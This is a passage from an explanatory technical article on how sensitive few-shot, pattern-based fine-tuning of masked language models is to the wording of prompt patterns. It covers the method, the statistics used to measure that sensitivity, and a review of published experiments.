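# Sensitivity of few-shot fine-tuned language models to the choice of prompt pattern, and whether learned components reduce it

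## Fine-tuning a language model on a few examples with a fill-in-the-blank pattern

Pattern-based fine-tuning trains a language model to sort texts into categories when only a few dozen labelled examples are available. A person rewrites each example as a text with a gap in it, picks one word to stand for each category, and trains the model to put the right word in the gap. A restaurant review might gain the ending `All in all, it was ___.`, with "great" standing for five stars and "terrible" for one. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, established the form of the method and most of the vocabulary that later work has kept. The person has to invent the added words, and wordings that make equally good sense to a human reader can produce models that differ in accuracy. Since 2020, researchers have tried to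 measure how much accuracy depends on the wording and to find ways of training that depend on it less.

### Masked language models and the classifier head

The models in question are masked language models, which learn to predict words hidden in ordinary text from the words on both sides of each gap. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made the approach popular with *BERT*. Their training procedure randomly selects 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) for prediction. It replaces most of the selected tokens with a mask token, a symbol that marks the gap, but swaps one in ten for a random token and leaves one in ten unchanged, because text in later use normally contains no mask. The training text needs no labels, so it can be very large. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT had been trained too little. They trained the same kind of model for longer, on over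 160 GB of text instead of BERT's 16 GB. The larger version, RoBERTa-large, has 355 million parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Schick and Schütze used it for their English experiments, as did several later groups.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that can fill gaps but has no particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, usually adjusting every weight. Devlin and colleagues add a new output layer, called a classifier head, to the model. The model condenses the input into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 in the larger BERT). The head multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row per label, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The matrix starts with random values, which does little harm on a task with 392,000 training examples. But even with a few thousand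 examples, Devlin and colleagues sometimes found the training of their larger model unstable. They restarted it several times and kept the best result.

Few-shot work uses far less labelled data. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, used 16 training examples per class, plus a development set of the same size for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Karimi Mahabadi, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2022) used the same numbers in *PERFECT*. A two-class task therefore has 32 examples for training and 32 for tuning. Limiting the development set matters as much as limiting the training set, since anyone with a thousand labelled examples for tuning could have trained on them instead. Schick and Schütze trained on 10 to 1,000 labelled examples in total and had no development set, but they assumed a large stock of unlabelled text from the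 same source.

With 32 examples, the randomly initialized classification head is an obstacle. For a two-class task on RoBERTa-large, it has 2,048 weights, which must all be learned from scratch from those examples. Predicting a word at a mask avoids this problem because the pretrained model already has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary, including "great" and "terrible", and pretraining has related those vectors to the contexts in which the words occur. Pattern-based fine-tuning reuses these vectors, adds no new weights, and keeps the task the same as in pretraining.

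The added words can also help by indicating what the task is. Schick and Schütze illustrate this with three restaurant comments. The first praises a pizza, the second complains that better sushi costs half as much, and the two have different labels. The third calls a pizza average and not worth the price. A reader can't tell from the two labelled comments which label the third should get, because it is about pizza like the first but complains about price like the second. Once the reader knows that the labels record whether a comment mentions prices, it is clear that the third should get the same label as the second.

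Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches by training RoBERTa-large on five random draws of 16 examples per class. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the head averaged 81.4% accuracy and a well-chosen pattern averaged 92.7%. On SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the averages were 48.4% and 77.2%. Schick and Schütze had earlier found that, with only ten labelled examples in total, the head scored 25.0% on a four-way news classification task, which is no better than chance. Their own method scored 87.5%, but it also used unlabelled text and several patterns at once, so a single pattern accounts for only part of the gap.

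Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the pattern's advantage over the head in labelled examples. They trained both kinds of model on samples ranging from ten examples to the full dataset, plotted accuracy against sample size, and averaged the horizontal distance between the two curves over the accuracies that both reached. The pattern was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. It was worth about 750 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 280 on RTE, a smaller entailment task. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the head did better, by the equivalent of about 420 examples. These estimates use the best-performing pattern for each task, so a single untested pattern may be worth less.

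The benefit is limited to small training sets. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a successor to BERT with 395 million parameters, on the full training data of seven classification datasets. The average score was 84.67 when the model predicted a word at the mask and 84.39 when it used a classifier head. This small difference may instead come from an extra round of training on instructions that the masked-word model had received beforehand.

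The method dates from 2020, when the best-known alternative was GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters that took its examples in the prompt and needed no weight updates. Such prompting is now the default, but small fine-tuned models are still used where the labels are fixed and the volume is high. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found BERT-type models competitive with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency, though with at least 25,000 training examples each. Results with 500 labels and a validation set are less favourable to small models. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, measured how far a prompted commercial model fell short of published, mostly fine-tuned systems. Small fine-tuned models closed a median 59% of that gap, while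 a fine-tuned open model of 27 billion parameters closed 97%.

### Patterns, verbalizers and the training loss

In Schick and Schütze's method, a person supplies a pattern and a verbalizer. The pattern, P, turns an input x into a text P(x) containing a mask. The input may be one text or several, such as two sentences to compare. The verbalizer, v, maps each label to a different word in the model's vocabulary. They fine-tune a separate model for each pattern-verbalizer pair. The original definition allows exactly one mask per text, so each label word must be a single token. Schick and Schütze later extended the method to longer label words by using several masks.

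Let M(w | z) be the score that the model M gives to the word w at the masked position of a text z. This score is the product of the word's output vector and the vector that the model computes for the mask, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The score of a label l for an input x is the score of the word that stands for it:

s(l | x) = M( v(l) | P(x) )

A softmax over the labels turns these scores into probabilities, with k running over all the labels of the task:

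q(l | x) = exp( s(l | x) ) / Σₖ exp( s(k | x) )

The training loss is the cross-entropy. For each training example, take the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, and add up the negative logarithms:

L = − Σ log q(l | x), summed over all training pairs (x, l)

The loss is near zero when the model assigns the correct label a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of M to reduce this loss, while P and v stay fixed.

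The denominator covers only the label words, so if a task uses "Yes" and "No", the scores of all other words in the vocabulary are ignored. Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training* that training therefore never discourages the model from preferring an irrelevant word, such as "oil", at the mask. Their variant of the method, ADAPET, normalises over the whole vocabulary instead. For a given model, both versions pick the same label because the denominator is the same for every label, but they update the weights differently during training.

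Schick and Schütze added a second term to the loss because a model trained on ten examples can quickly lose what it learned in pretraining. While learning the task, the model also keeps predicting hidden words in unlabelled text. The total loss is (1 − α) times the cross-entropy on the task plus α times the loss on the hidden words, with α = 0.0001. They made α this small because the hidden-word loss is typically much larger than the cross-entropy. The second term helped most with ten training examples and sometimes hurt performance with more.

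Their worked example asks whether two sentences agree or contradict each other. The input is the pair (Mia likes pie, Mia hates pie), and the pattern puts a question mark after the first sentence, then the mask, a comma and the second sentence:

`Mia likes pie? ___, Mia hates pie.`

The label words are "Yes" and "No". The printed paper uses "Yes" for contradiction and "No" for agreement, presumably by mistake, since "Yes, Mia hates pie" is not a natural answer to "Mia likes pie?". Gao and colleagues and Tam and colleagues both use "Yes" for entailment and "No" for its opposite, so "No" stands for contradiction here.

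Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the model gives "No" a score of 4 at the mask and "Yes" a score of 2. The exponentials are 54.6 and 7.4, so the probability of contradiction ("No") is 54.6 / 62.0, or 0.88, and that of agreement ("Yes") is 0.12. The model therefore predicts contradiction. If this is a training example and contradiction is the correct label, it adds −log 0.88 = 0.13 to the loss, and the next update slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the correct label were agreement, the example would add 2.13, and the update would shift the scores much more strongly in the opposite direction. At test time, the model receives the new input in the same pattern and predicts the label whose word scores highest, with no further update.

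### What the practitioner decides by hand

Nothing in the task singles out that pattern. Schick and Schütze also used one with quotation marks around the sentences, and it would be just as natural to ask the question outright:

- `"Mia likes pie"? ___, "Mia hates pie".`
- `Mia likes pie. Mia hates pie. Do these two sentences agree? ___.`

"Yes" and "No" fit both patterns. A human reader would give the same answer with either, but the model receives different tokens around the mask and so computes a different vector at the mask position. The two label words therefore start fine-tuning with different scores under each pattern.

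Anyone who writes a pattern-verbalizer pair makes at least five choices, often without noticing. In the table, a and b are the parts of the input. The alternatives come from Schick and Schütze's experiments, except for the reversed order, which Gao and colleagues tried.

| Decision | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to a restaurant review | `a. All in all, it was ___.` | `a In summary, the restaurant is ___.` |
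| Punctuation around a sentence pair | `a? ___, b` | `"a"? ___, "b"` |
| Place of the mask in a news item (headline a, body b) | `a (___) b` | `a b (___)` |
| Order of the inputs | `a? ___, b` | `b? ___, a` |
| Label words for a sentence pair | Yes, No, Maybe | Right, Wrong, Maybe |

Two options for each decision already make 32 combinations, and the few-shot setting makes it very hard to find the best one by trying them all. On a development set of 32 examples, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by three percentage points, so chance can easily decide between candidates with similar scores. Trying more candidates makes it more likely that the winner was merely lucky. Schick and Schütze, who had no development set, regarded choosing among patterns as a key challenge for their approach. They responded by training a model for every pattern they thought sensible and combining the results,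 a procedure they named pattern-exploiting training, or PET. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later replaced the written pattern with adapters, which are small trained layers inserted into an otherwise frozen model.

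## Measuring sensitivity with the average, the worst case and the spread

Suppose two models, each trained with a different pattern, score 88% and 84%. The gap may come from the wording of the patterns, the 32 training examples, or the random numbers used in training. An experimenter has to train many models and vary each of these separately to tell which caused the gap.

### A grid of patterns, samples and seeds

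Experimenters usually write several patterns, draw several training samples from a larger labelled pool and pick several random seeds. They then train a model for every combination and score all the models on the same test set. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used five training samples and four seeds, or 20 runs per pattern. With five pattern-verbalizer pairs, the usual number in their study, this makes 100 runs per dataset. For some datasets, the pairs differ in their label words as well as their patterns.

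All patterns should use the same samples and seeds. If each pattern had its own samples, one might score higher only because its examples were more informative.

The invented grid below gives accuracies in percent for three patterns, with four runs of each. The variance is the average squared distance of a pattern's scores from their mean.

| Pattern | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Variance |
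|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 90 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 0.5 |
| B | 86 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 87 | 5 |
| C | 70 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 80 | 38 |

Three figures condense such a grid. With N runs in total and s for the score of a run, they are:

- average: m = (1/N) Σ s
- worst case: w = the smallest s
- standard deviation: σ = √( (1/N) Σ (s − m)² )

Here the average is 85.3, the worst case is 70 and the standard deviation is 5.4. (Some software divides by N − 1 instead of N, which gives 5.7.)

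The average is the expected score from picking one of the three patterns at random and training once. It is the right figure for comparing methods over many uses, but it does not measure risk, because twelve runs that all scored 85.3 would have the same average. The worst case does reflect risk, which matters to someone who will train one model and deploy it. But it depends on only one of the twelve runs, and it would be 70 whether one run had failed or six.

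The standard deviation uses every run, so one odd result affects it less. It treats a run far above the average the same as one equally far below, though only the second is a problem. A low standard deviation is good only when the average is high. For example, a two-class model that always predicts the same label has a standard deviation of zero, because it scores 50% on a balanced test set with any pattern and any sample.

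### How much of the spread comes from the pattern

A standard deviation of 5.4 mixes two things. Scores differ between patterns, and they also differ between runs of one pattern. When every pattern has the same number of runs, the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = mean of the variances within each pattern + variance of the pattern means

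The variance within patterns is the mean of 0.5, 5 and 38, which is 14.5. The pattern means of 89, 87 and 80 differ from the overall average by 3.7, 1.7 and −5.3 points. The variance between patterns is the mean of the squares of these differences, which is 14.9. The two variances add up to 29.4, which gives a standard deviation of 5.4 points. About half of the variance in this grid lies between patterns.

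That 51% share overestimates the pattern's effect. Each pattern mean rests on only four runs, so the means would differ somewhat even if the three patterns were equally good. The variance of a single run, corrected for the small number of runs, is 14.5 × 4/3, or 19.3. A mean of four runs has a quarter of that variance, 4.8, so chance alone would give three such means a between part of about 4.8 × 2/3 = 3.2. Subtracting this leaves 11.7 for the patterns, against 19.3 for run noise, which lowers the pattern's share to 38%. This estimate also depends heavily on one run. If the failed run of pattern C had scored 82 instead of 70, the between part would have been 6.2 before any correction.

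A study that runs each pattern only once cannot separate the effect of the pattern from noise, so all the noise is counted as part of that effect. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, make this objection to much of the research on prompted models, whose answers vary because the software samples words at random. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 answers to each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. A study with one answer per prompt could easily have mistaken that 34% for an effect of the prompt. Half of the prompts were deliberate strategies, such as assigning the model a creative persona, so the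 36% is not an estimate of the effect of rewording alone.

The within part can be split further when all patterns share the same training samples. Suppose each column of the table is one training sample. The column averages are 81.3, 88.7, 87.0 and 84.3, so the first sample gives the lowest average across the three patterns. Differences between the samples account for 7.7 of the within part of 14.5. The other 6.8 comes from particular combinations of pattern and sample, and from noise. For example, the first sample lowers pattern A's score very little but lowers pattern C's by ten points.

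Such interactions can lead researchers to blame the wrong factor. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) note in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data to the Effects* that early studies of prompting with worked examples found accuracy very sensitive to the order of the examples, but later studies found that this sensitivity disappeared when the examples were chosen more carefully. Pecher and colleagues therefore vary one factor while holding the others fixed, repeat this for many settings of the others, and average the resulting standard deviations. They then subtract the standard deviation that the other factors produce from that average, and divide the difference by the standard deviation over all runs. A score above zero means the factor contributes more to the variation in results than all the others together.

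For the pattern in the invented grid, with the columns as samples, the calculation is (3.9 − 2.8) / 5.4, or about 0.2, so the pattern matters slightly more than the sample here. Pecher and colleagues used their method to measure random factors, such as the order of the examples and the initial weights, rather than the prompt format, which they treated as a deliberate choice. Their fine-tuning experiments took 1,000 runs for each factor, which shows that separating the effects cleanly can take a lot of computation.

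### The worst case falls as runs are added

Adding a run to an experiment can lower the worst score but never raise it. If two methods behave identically, the one with more runs will therefore tend to have a lower worst score.

For scores that follow a normal distribution, the size of this effect is known. The expected distance of the lowest of n scores from the mean, in standard deviations, is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

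where φ is the standard normal density, Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, and the integral runs over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form and computes it numerically. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut that needs only a calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. It agrees with the integral to within about 0.01 for 20 and for 100 runs.

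| Number of runs | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | In points, if the standard deviation is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

Going from 20 runs to 100 lowers the expected worst case by 0.64 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of five points, that is a drop of 3.2 points, which makes a method look more fragile even though only the number of runs has changed. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compare the worst case from 100 runs of pattern-based fine-tuning, averaged over patterns, with the worst case from 20 runs of their adapter method.

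Real few-shot scores are often not normally distributed. Occasionally a run fails outright, which gives the distribution a long lower tail and makes the worst case depend even more on the number of runs. In the invented grid, the score of 70 is 2.8 standard deviations below the average, whereas the lowest of twelve runs from a normal distribution would typically be about 1.6 below.

The remedy is to compare equal numbers of runs, which needs no new training. An experimenter with twelve runs of one method and four of another can take every possible set of four from the twelve and average their minima. For the invented grid, this gives 78.7 instead of 70. If the experimenter instead settles on one pattern in advance and trains four times, the expected worst case is 80.7, the average of the three patterns' lowest scores (88, 84 and 70). Another option is to report a low percentile, such as the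 score that 90% of runs exceed. More runs make a percentile more precise without steadily lowering it.

### Why the best pattern's score is out of reach

Pattern A averages 89 in the invented grid, 3.7 points above the overall average. The experimenter knows that A is the best pattern only from the test labels. Someone with 32 training examples and 32 development examples would not know this, so 89 is a misleading estimate of what the method can achieve in practice.

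If a model's true accuracy is 89%, its measured accuracy on 32 development examples has a standard error of 5.5 points, far more than the two-point gap between patterns A and B. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 1,000 labelled examples. Choosing the best run after seeing the results is even more misleading. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) reports that BERT can outperform its successors if researchers fine-tune it many times and keep the best result.

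In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how well small development sets guide such choices. They used pattern-based fine-tuning to train DeBERTa, a later model of the BERT type, on seven language-understanding tasks with 64 labelled examples each. For each task they searched over patterns, learning rates, numbers of training steps and evaluation frequencies. They then calculated the rank correlation between the development and test scores, which is 1 when both sets of scores put the settings in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

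How well development scores predicted test scores depended on how Zheng and colleagues divided the 64 examples. In four-fold cross-validation, each run trains on 48 examples and uses the other 16 for development. The rank correlation between development and test scores averaged 0.44 over the tasks, but it was −0.05 on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task, so the development scores were useless there. Zheng and colleagues proposed Multi-Splits, which repeatedly divides the examples at random into two sets of 32. Its correlation averaged 0.72 and ranged from 0.40 to 0.95 across tasks. The settings it selected scored 79.0 on the test sets, compared with 78.7 for those selected by cross-validation.

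That 0.3-point advantage is too small to mean much. It matters more that Multi-Splits trained on a third fewer examples without performing worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of selecting the best model, rather than a shortage of training data, limits few-shot performance. Their correlations cover all the settings together, so they don't show how hard it is to select the pattern alone.

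Multi-Splits also has a practical advantage for measuring stability. The number of runs is independent of the size of the sets, so an experimenter can keep adding runs until the average settles. In cross-validation, adding runs shrinks each development set.

Zheng and colleagues used this procedure to re-test published methods with 32 labelled examples. With ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, all six methods tested on COPA, a task about causes and effects, scored lower than in the earlier papers. The score of the full PET procedure, which reuses its own predictions on unlabelled text, fell from 95.0 to 84.0. Some rankings also changed. In earlier papers ADAPET, the variant of Tam and colleagues, had beaten P-tuning, which learns part of the prompt as vectors, on COPA and had lost to it on WiC. The new tests reversed both results. ADAPET's average lead over PET was 3.7 points with ALBERT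 and zero with DeBERTa. Differences of a few points between few-shot methods in papers from 2020 and 2021 are therefore somewhat suspect, particularly where the papers used different protocols.

Zheng and colleagues select one pattern and then vary the data split, so the standard deviations they report include only the variance within a pattern and do not measure sensitivity to the choice of pattern. A method with no written pattern also has no variance between patterns. Its standard deviation can therefore be lower than that of pattern-based fine-tuning over several patterns, even if its training is just as noisy.

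### Changing the pattern before or after training

In the grid, the experimenter trains a new model for each pattern and tests it with the same pattern. The resulting differences are training-pattern sensitivity. To measure test-wording sensitivity, the experimenter instead takes one trained model and changes only the wording of its test inputs. This needs no further training, and the spread over seeds is not part of the measurement. For example, Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, computes the standard deviation across rewordings separately for each trained model, then averages over seeds.

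Sensitivity to the training pattern and sensitivity to the test wording can differ widely. Models trained with different patterns might all reach 89%, yet each might drop to 60% when tested with any wording but its own. Another model might keep its score under every rewording at test time, even though the choice of training pattern had lowered that score by ten points. Training-pattern sensitivity matters for few-shot classifiers, because software usually wraps every input in the same pattern and nobody rewords it after training. Test-wording sensitivity matters when users write their own instructions, and most recent work on large models measures this kind.

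A stable overall score can also hide unstable answers. Suppose two wordings each give 90% accuracy on the same 100 texts, but the first leads to errors on texts 1 to 10 and the second on texts 11 to 20. The variance in accuracy is zero, yet for 20 of the texts, whether the answer is right depends on the wording.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this second kind of variation. They score each answer as 1 or 0 and split the variance of the scores into an item part and a prompt part. The item part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the prompt part comes from the same question being answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. In the example with 100 texts, the item part is 0.04 and the prompt part is 0.05, so the prompt accounts for 56% of the total variance of 0.09, even though accuracy did not change.

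They tested open models along with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025. Their main result is that rewordings, typos and formatting changes account for up to half of the variance in a given model's single answers. Average accuracy changed much less. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst of the tested paraphrases lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning enabled. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) also argues for measuring single answers, having found that the best wording often differs from one example to the next.

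Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once, so the part of the variation they attribute to the prompt includes any randomness in the models' answers, and they describe it as an upper bound. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data variance, which comes from the choice of test questions, from prediction variance, which comes from random differences between answers to the same question. Once trained, a fine-tuned classifier that picks the highest-scoring label word has practically no prediction variance, so if its answer changes with the wording, the wording is the cause.

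### When the scoring method produces the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in the literature comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the models in two ways.

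The first way of scoring answers followed common practice. On multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options, which they could do only for the four open models. On two open-ended benchmarks, a program extracted the answer by fixed rules and compared it with the reference. For example, "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years". The second way was to give another language model the question, the reference and the model's written answer, and have it judge whether the two answers matched.

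On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the language-model judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Older models showed the same effect, with the standard deviation for Llama 2 falling from 14 points to 2. The two scoring methods gave similar results on a mathematics benchmark, where the extraction program could recognise equivalent expressions, so the problem was crude matching rather than the use of a program as such.

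A judge that is too lenient could hide real differences, but when Hua and colleagues had three people check 3,600 answers, the majority verdicts largely agreed with the judge's. In the same check, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, for 73% of the questions, so at least one template changed the verdict for the other 27%. On ARC-Challenge the figure was 14%, for the model whose overall accuracy hardly changed. Hua and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that overall scores are stable, but much weaker evidence that single answers are.

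More templates or more runs would not have exposed the problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging reduces the error from the choice of prompt and from random variation between runs, but the effect of the scoring method stays the same until someone tries a different one.

Only part of this critique can apply to pattern-based fine-tuning. The classifier only chooses between its label words, so rigid answer matching never causes a correct answer to be missed because of unusual phrasing.

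Scoring by likelihood is different because the classifier itself works this way. In the pattern `The food made me ___.` with the label words "great" and "terrible", the natural completions are words like "happy" and "sick", and a pretrained model may give those words scores that reflect the review correctly. The two label words fit the gap badly, so the order of their scores may depend more on how common each word is than on the review. Testing this pattern before fine-tuning would therefore understate what the model could do with better label words, which is the kind of error Hua and colleagues describe.

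After fine-tuning, it is harder to call the result an artefact, because training has adjusted this comparison between the label words and the deployed classifier uses it to make decisions. If the model trained with this pattern scores 80% and the one trained with another scores 89%, users of the first will get more wrong labels. The critique may explain the gap, since training on 32 examples has more to correct when a pattern starts with badly fitting label words, but it is no reason to dismiss the gap as a measurement error.

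## How much the result depends on the pattern, and on which part of it

Published gaps between models trained with different patterns range from about 1 point to 14 points. The choice of model can't explain all of this range, because three of the main studies used RoBERTa-large and still reached different conclusions about whether the pattern matters.

### Gaps between single patterns

Schick and Schütze compared their pattern-verbalizer pairs after training on ten labelled examples, using three seeds. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the worst and best pairs on each task.

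| Task | Classes | Pairs | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (star rating of a restaurant review) | 5 | 4 | 39.6 | 52.4 | 12.8 |
| AG's News (subject of a news item) | 4 | 6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 2.9 |
| Yahoo Questions (topic of a question) | 10 | 6 | 50.2 | 63.6 | 13.4 |
| MNLI (relation between two sentences) | 3 | 4 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 3.8 |

Some gap would appear even if all the pairs were equally good, because the table compares the highest-scoring pair with the lowest. If each score is an average over three seeds, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.2 times the standard deviation of a single run when there are four pairs, and 1.5 times when there are six. A standard deviation of two points would explain the whole gap on AG's News, and three points would explain the gap on MNLI, but the gaps on Yelp and Yahoo would require 11 and 9 points. In *MEAL*, Köksal, Schick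 and Schütze (2022) measured average standard deviations between seeds of 0.9 to 4.9 points on five tasks, though with another model and more training examples. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps on Yelp and Yahoo.

The four Yelp patterns share the same label words, so the gap of 12.8 points must come from the patterns themselves:

- `It was ___. a`
- `Just ___! a`
- `a. All in all, it was ___.`
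- `a In summary, the restaurant is ___.`

Two of the patterns put the mask before the review and two put it after. Schick and Schütze give only the highest and lowest scores, so the gap between them could come from the wording, the position of the mask, or both. On MNLI, the pairs also differ in their label words.

The same patterns can matter a lot on one task and hardly at all on another. The six patterns for AG's News and Yahoo were the same, except that one had "Question" in place of "News", but the gap was more than four times as large on Yahoo.

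Fine-tuning also removes some of the differences between patterns. Without any training, the scores of the six patterns on AG's News had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, so the best and worst must have been at least 13 points apart. Training on ten labelled examples reduced that gap to 2.9 points. On Yahoo, the gap must have been at least 16 points before training and was still 13.4 points afterwards.

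In a pilot study, Gao and colleagues changed one pattern piece by piece. They trained on 48 examples from SNLI, with "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" as the label words. In the table, a is the premise and b is the hypothesis, the sentence that may or may not follow from the premise. Each row covers five samples of the training data.

| Pattern | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| `a? ___, b` | 77.2 | 3.7 |
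| `a. ___, b` | 76.2 | 3.3 |
| `a? ___ b` | 74.9 | 3.0 |
| `a b ___` | 65.8 | 2.4 |
| `b? ___, a` | 62.9 | 4.1 |

Replacing the question mark with a full stop lowered the score by 1.0 point and dropping the comma lowered it by 2.3, differences too small to distinguish from noise with only five samples. Moving the mask to the end lowered the score by 11.4 points, although that pattern also lacks the punctuation. Swapping the two sentences lowered it by 14.3 points, several times more than noise would explain.

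A careful person could easily have chosen the swapped pattern, which puts the hypothesis first. An example of entailment might then read `A man is outdoors? Yes, a man is walking his dog in the park.`, which is arguably more natural than the reverse. Schick and Schütze put the hypothesis first in their later patterns for entailment tasks, and Le Scao and Rush reused those patterns. How natural a pattern sounds is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work.

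### Noise from seeds and training samples

Le Scao and Rush ran a much larger experiment and reached the opposite conclusion, that the variance between seeds is usually larger than any gain from a better pattern. They trained RoBERTa-large 1,892 times, on eight tasks and at many training-set sizes, including runs with a classifier head and runs with altered label words. For each pattern, they plotted the median score against the number of training examples. The confidence intervals of these curves largely overlapped in nearly every experiment.

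The exception was BoolQ, the yes-or-no question task. With little training data, one of the three patterns for this task did clearly better than the others. The patterns differ in their wording and in where they put the passage. With p for the passage and q for the question, `p. Question: q? Answer: ___.` labels the question and the answer. The other two lead into the question with a phrase that refers to the passage, which comes first in one of them and last in the other.

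Although there were 1,892 runs in total, each pattern had only four at each training-set size. By the usual formula, a 95% confidence interval for the mean of four runs extends 1.6 standard deviations to either side. Two such intervals can overlap even if the means are three standard deviations apart, which is 12 points if the standard deviation is four. Any single overlap is therefore weak evidence that two patterns are equally good. The results on MultiRC, where the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, are more convincing. The differences between its three patterns were inconsistent from one training-set size to the next, as expected from noise.

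Le Scao and Rush also found that the scores were far from normally distributed, with occasional runs that did very badly. They estimated how many labelled examples a pattern is worth using the best run at each training-set size, and some estimates change greatly with the average run instead. On WiC, using the average turns the pattern's disadvantage of 424 examples relative to the classifier head into an advantage of 447.

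Köksal and colleagues studied this noise in more detail by training ALBERT on five samples of 32 RTE examples, with 20 seeds for each sample. For one sample, the best and worst seeds were 23.5 points apart. Accuracy also differed by up to 13.7 points between samples. Both figures are extremes picked from a large experiment. Twenty normally distributed scores typically span 3.7 standard deviations, so a 23.5-point span implies a standard deviation of about six points. Averaged over the five samples, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.9 points on RTE and between 0.9 and 2.3 on the other four tasks.

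Köksal and colleagues trained each of these models on four patterns at once, so their figures do not measure the noise in training with a single pattern. When they trained with single patterns, they averaged the predictions of four models, which removes part of the noise.

Pattern-based fine-tuning adds no new weights, so the seed determines only the order of the examples and the dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Two RTE runs that differed only in their seed still reached 71.5% and 58.5% accuracy. The training loss was close to zero in both, so identifying the failed run would have required extra labelled data. Training for longer at a lower learning rate made the runs more alike but lowered average accuracy on most tasks. Averaging the predictions of five runs roughly halved the standard deviation and slightly raised accuracy. Even with averaging,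 accuracy varied with the choice of training sample, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points on RTE but only 0.7 on SST-5, a five-way version of the film-review task.

The 23.5-point difference between seeds is not comparable to the 13-point difference between patterns on Yelp and Yahoo, because the first is between two single runs and the second is between the scores of whole patterns. A practitioner can reduce seed noise by training several models and averaging their predictions, but if they all use the same poor pattern, its disadvantage remains.

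Results from larger models are also noisy. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, which predict the next word instead of a masked one. With 16 training examples, accuracy varied widely across ten training samples. But all their fine-tuning results use one minimal pattern, which only adds a question mark after the two sentences, so they don't measure how much the choice of pattern matters in fine-tuning.

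Their finding that the pattern matters a great deal applies to in-context learning, where the examples are in the prompt and the weights do not change. On MNLI and RTE, only the largest OPT model benefited from more explicit patterns, such as one containing `Yes or No?`. On RTE, Pythia models of every tested size did poorly in context with the minimal pattern. Fine-tuning with the same pattern brought each model to within about five points of its in-context accuracy with a more explicit pattern. This agrees with the AG's News result, where training also made up for much of a pattern's initial weakness.

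### Instructive, irrelevant and misleading patterns

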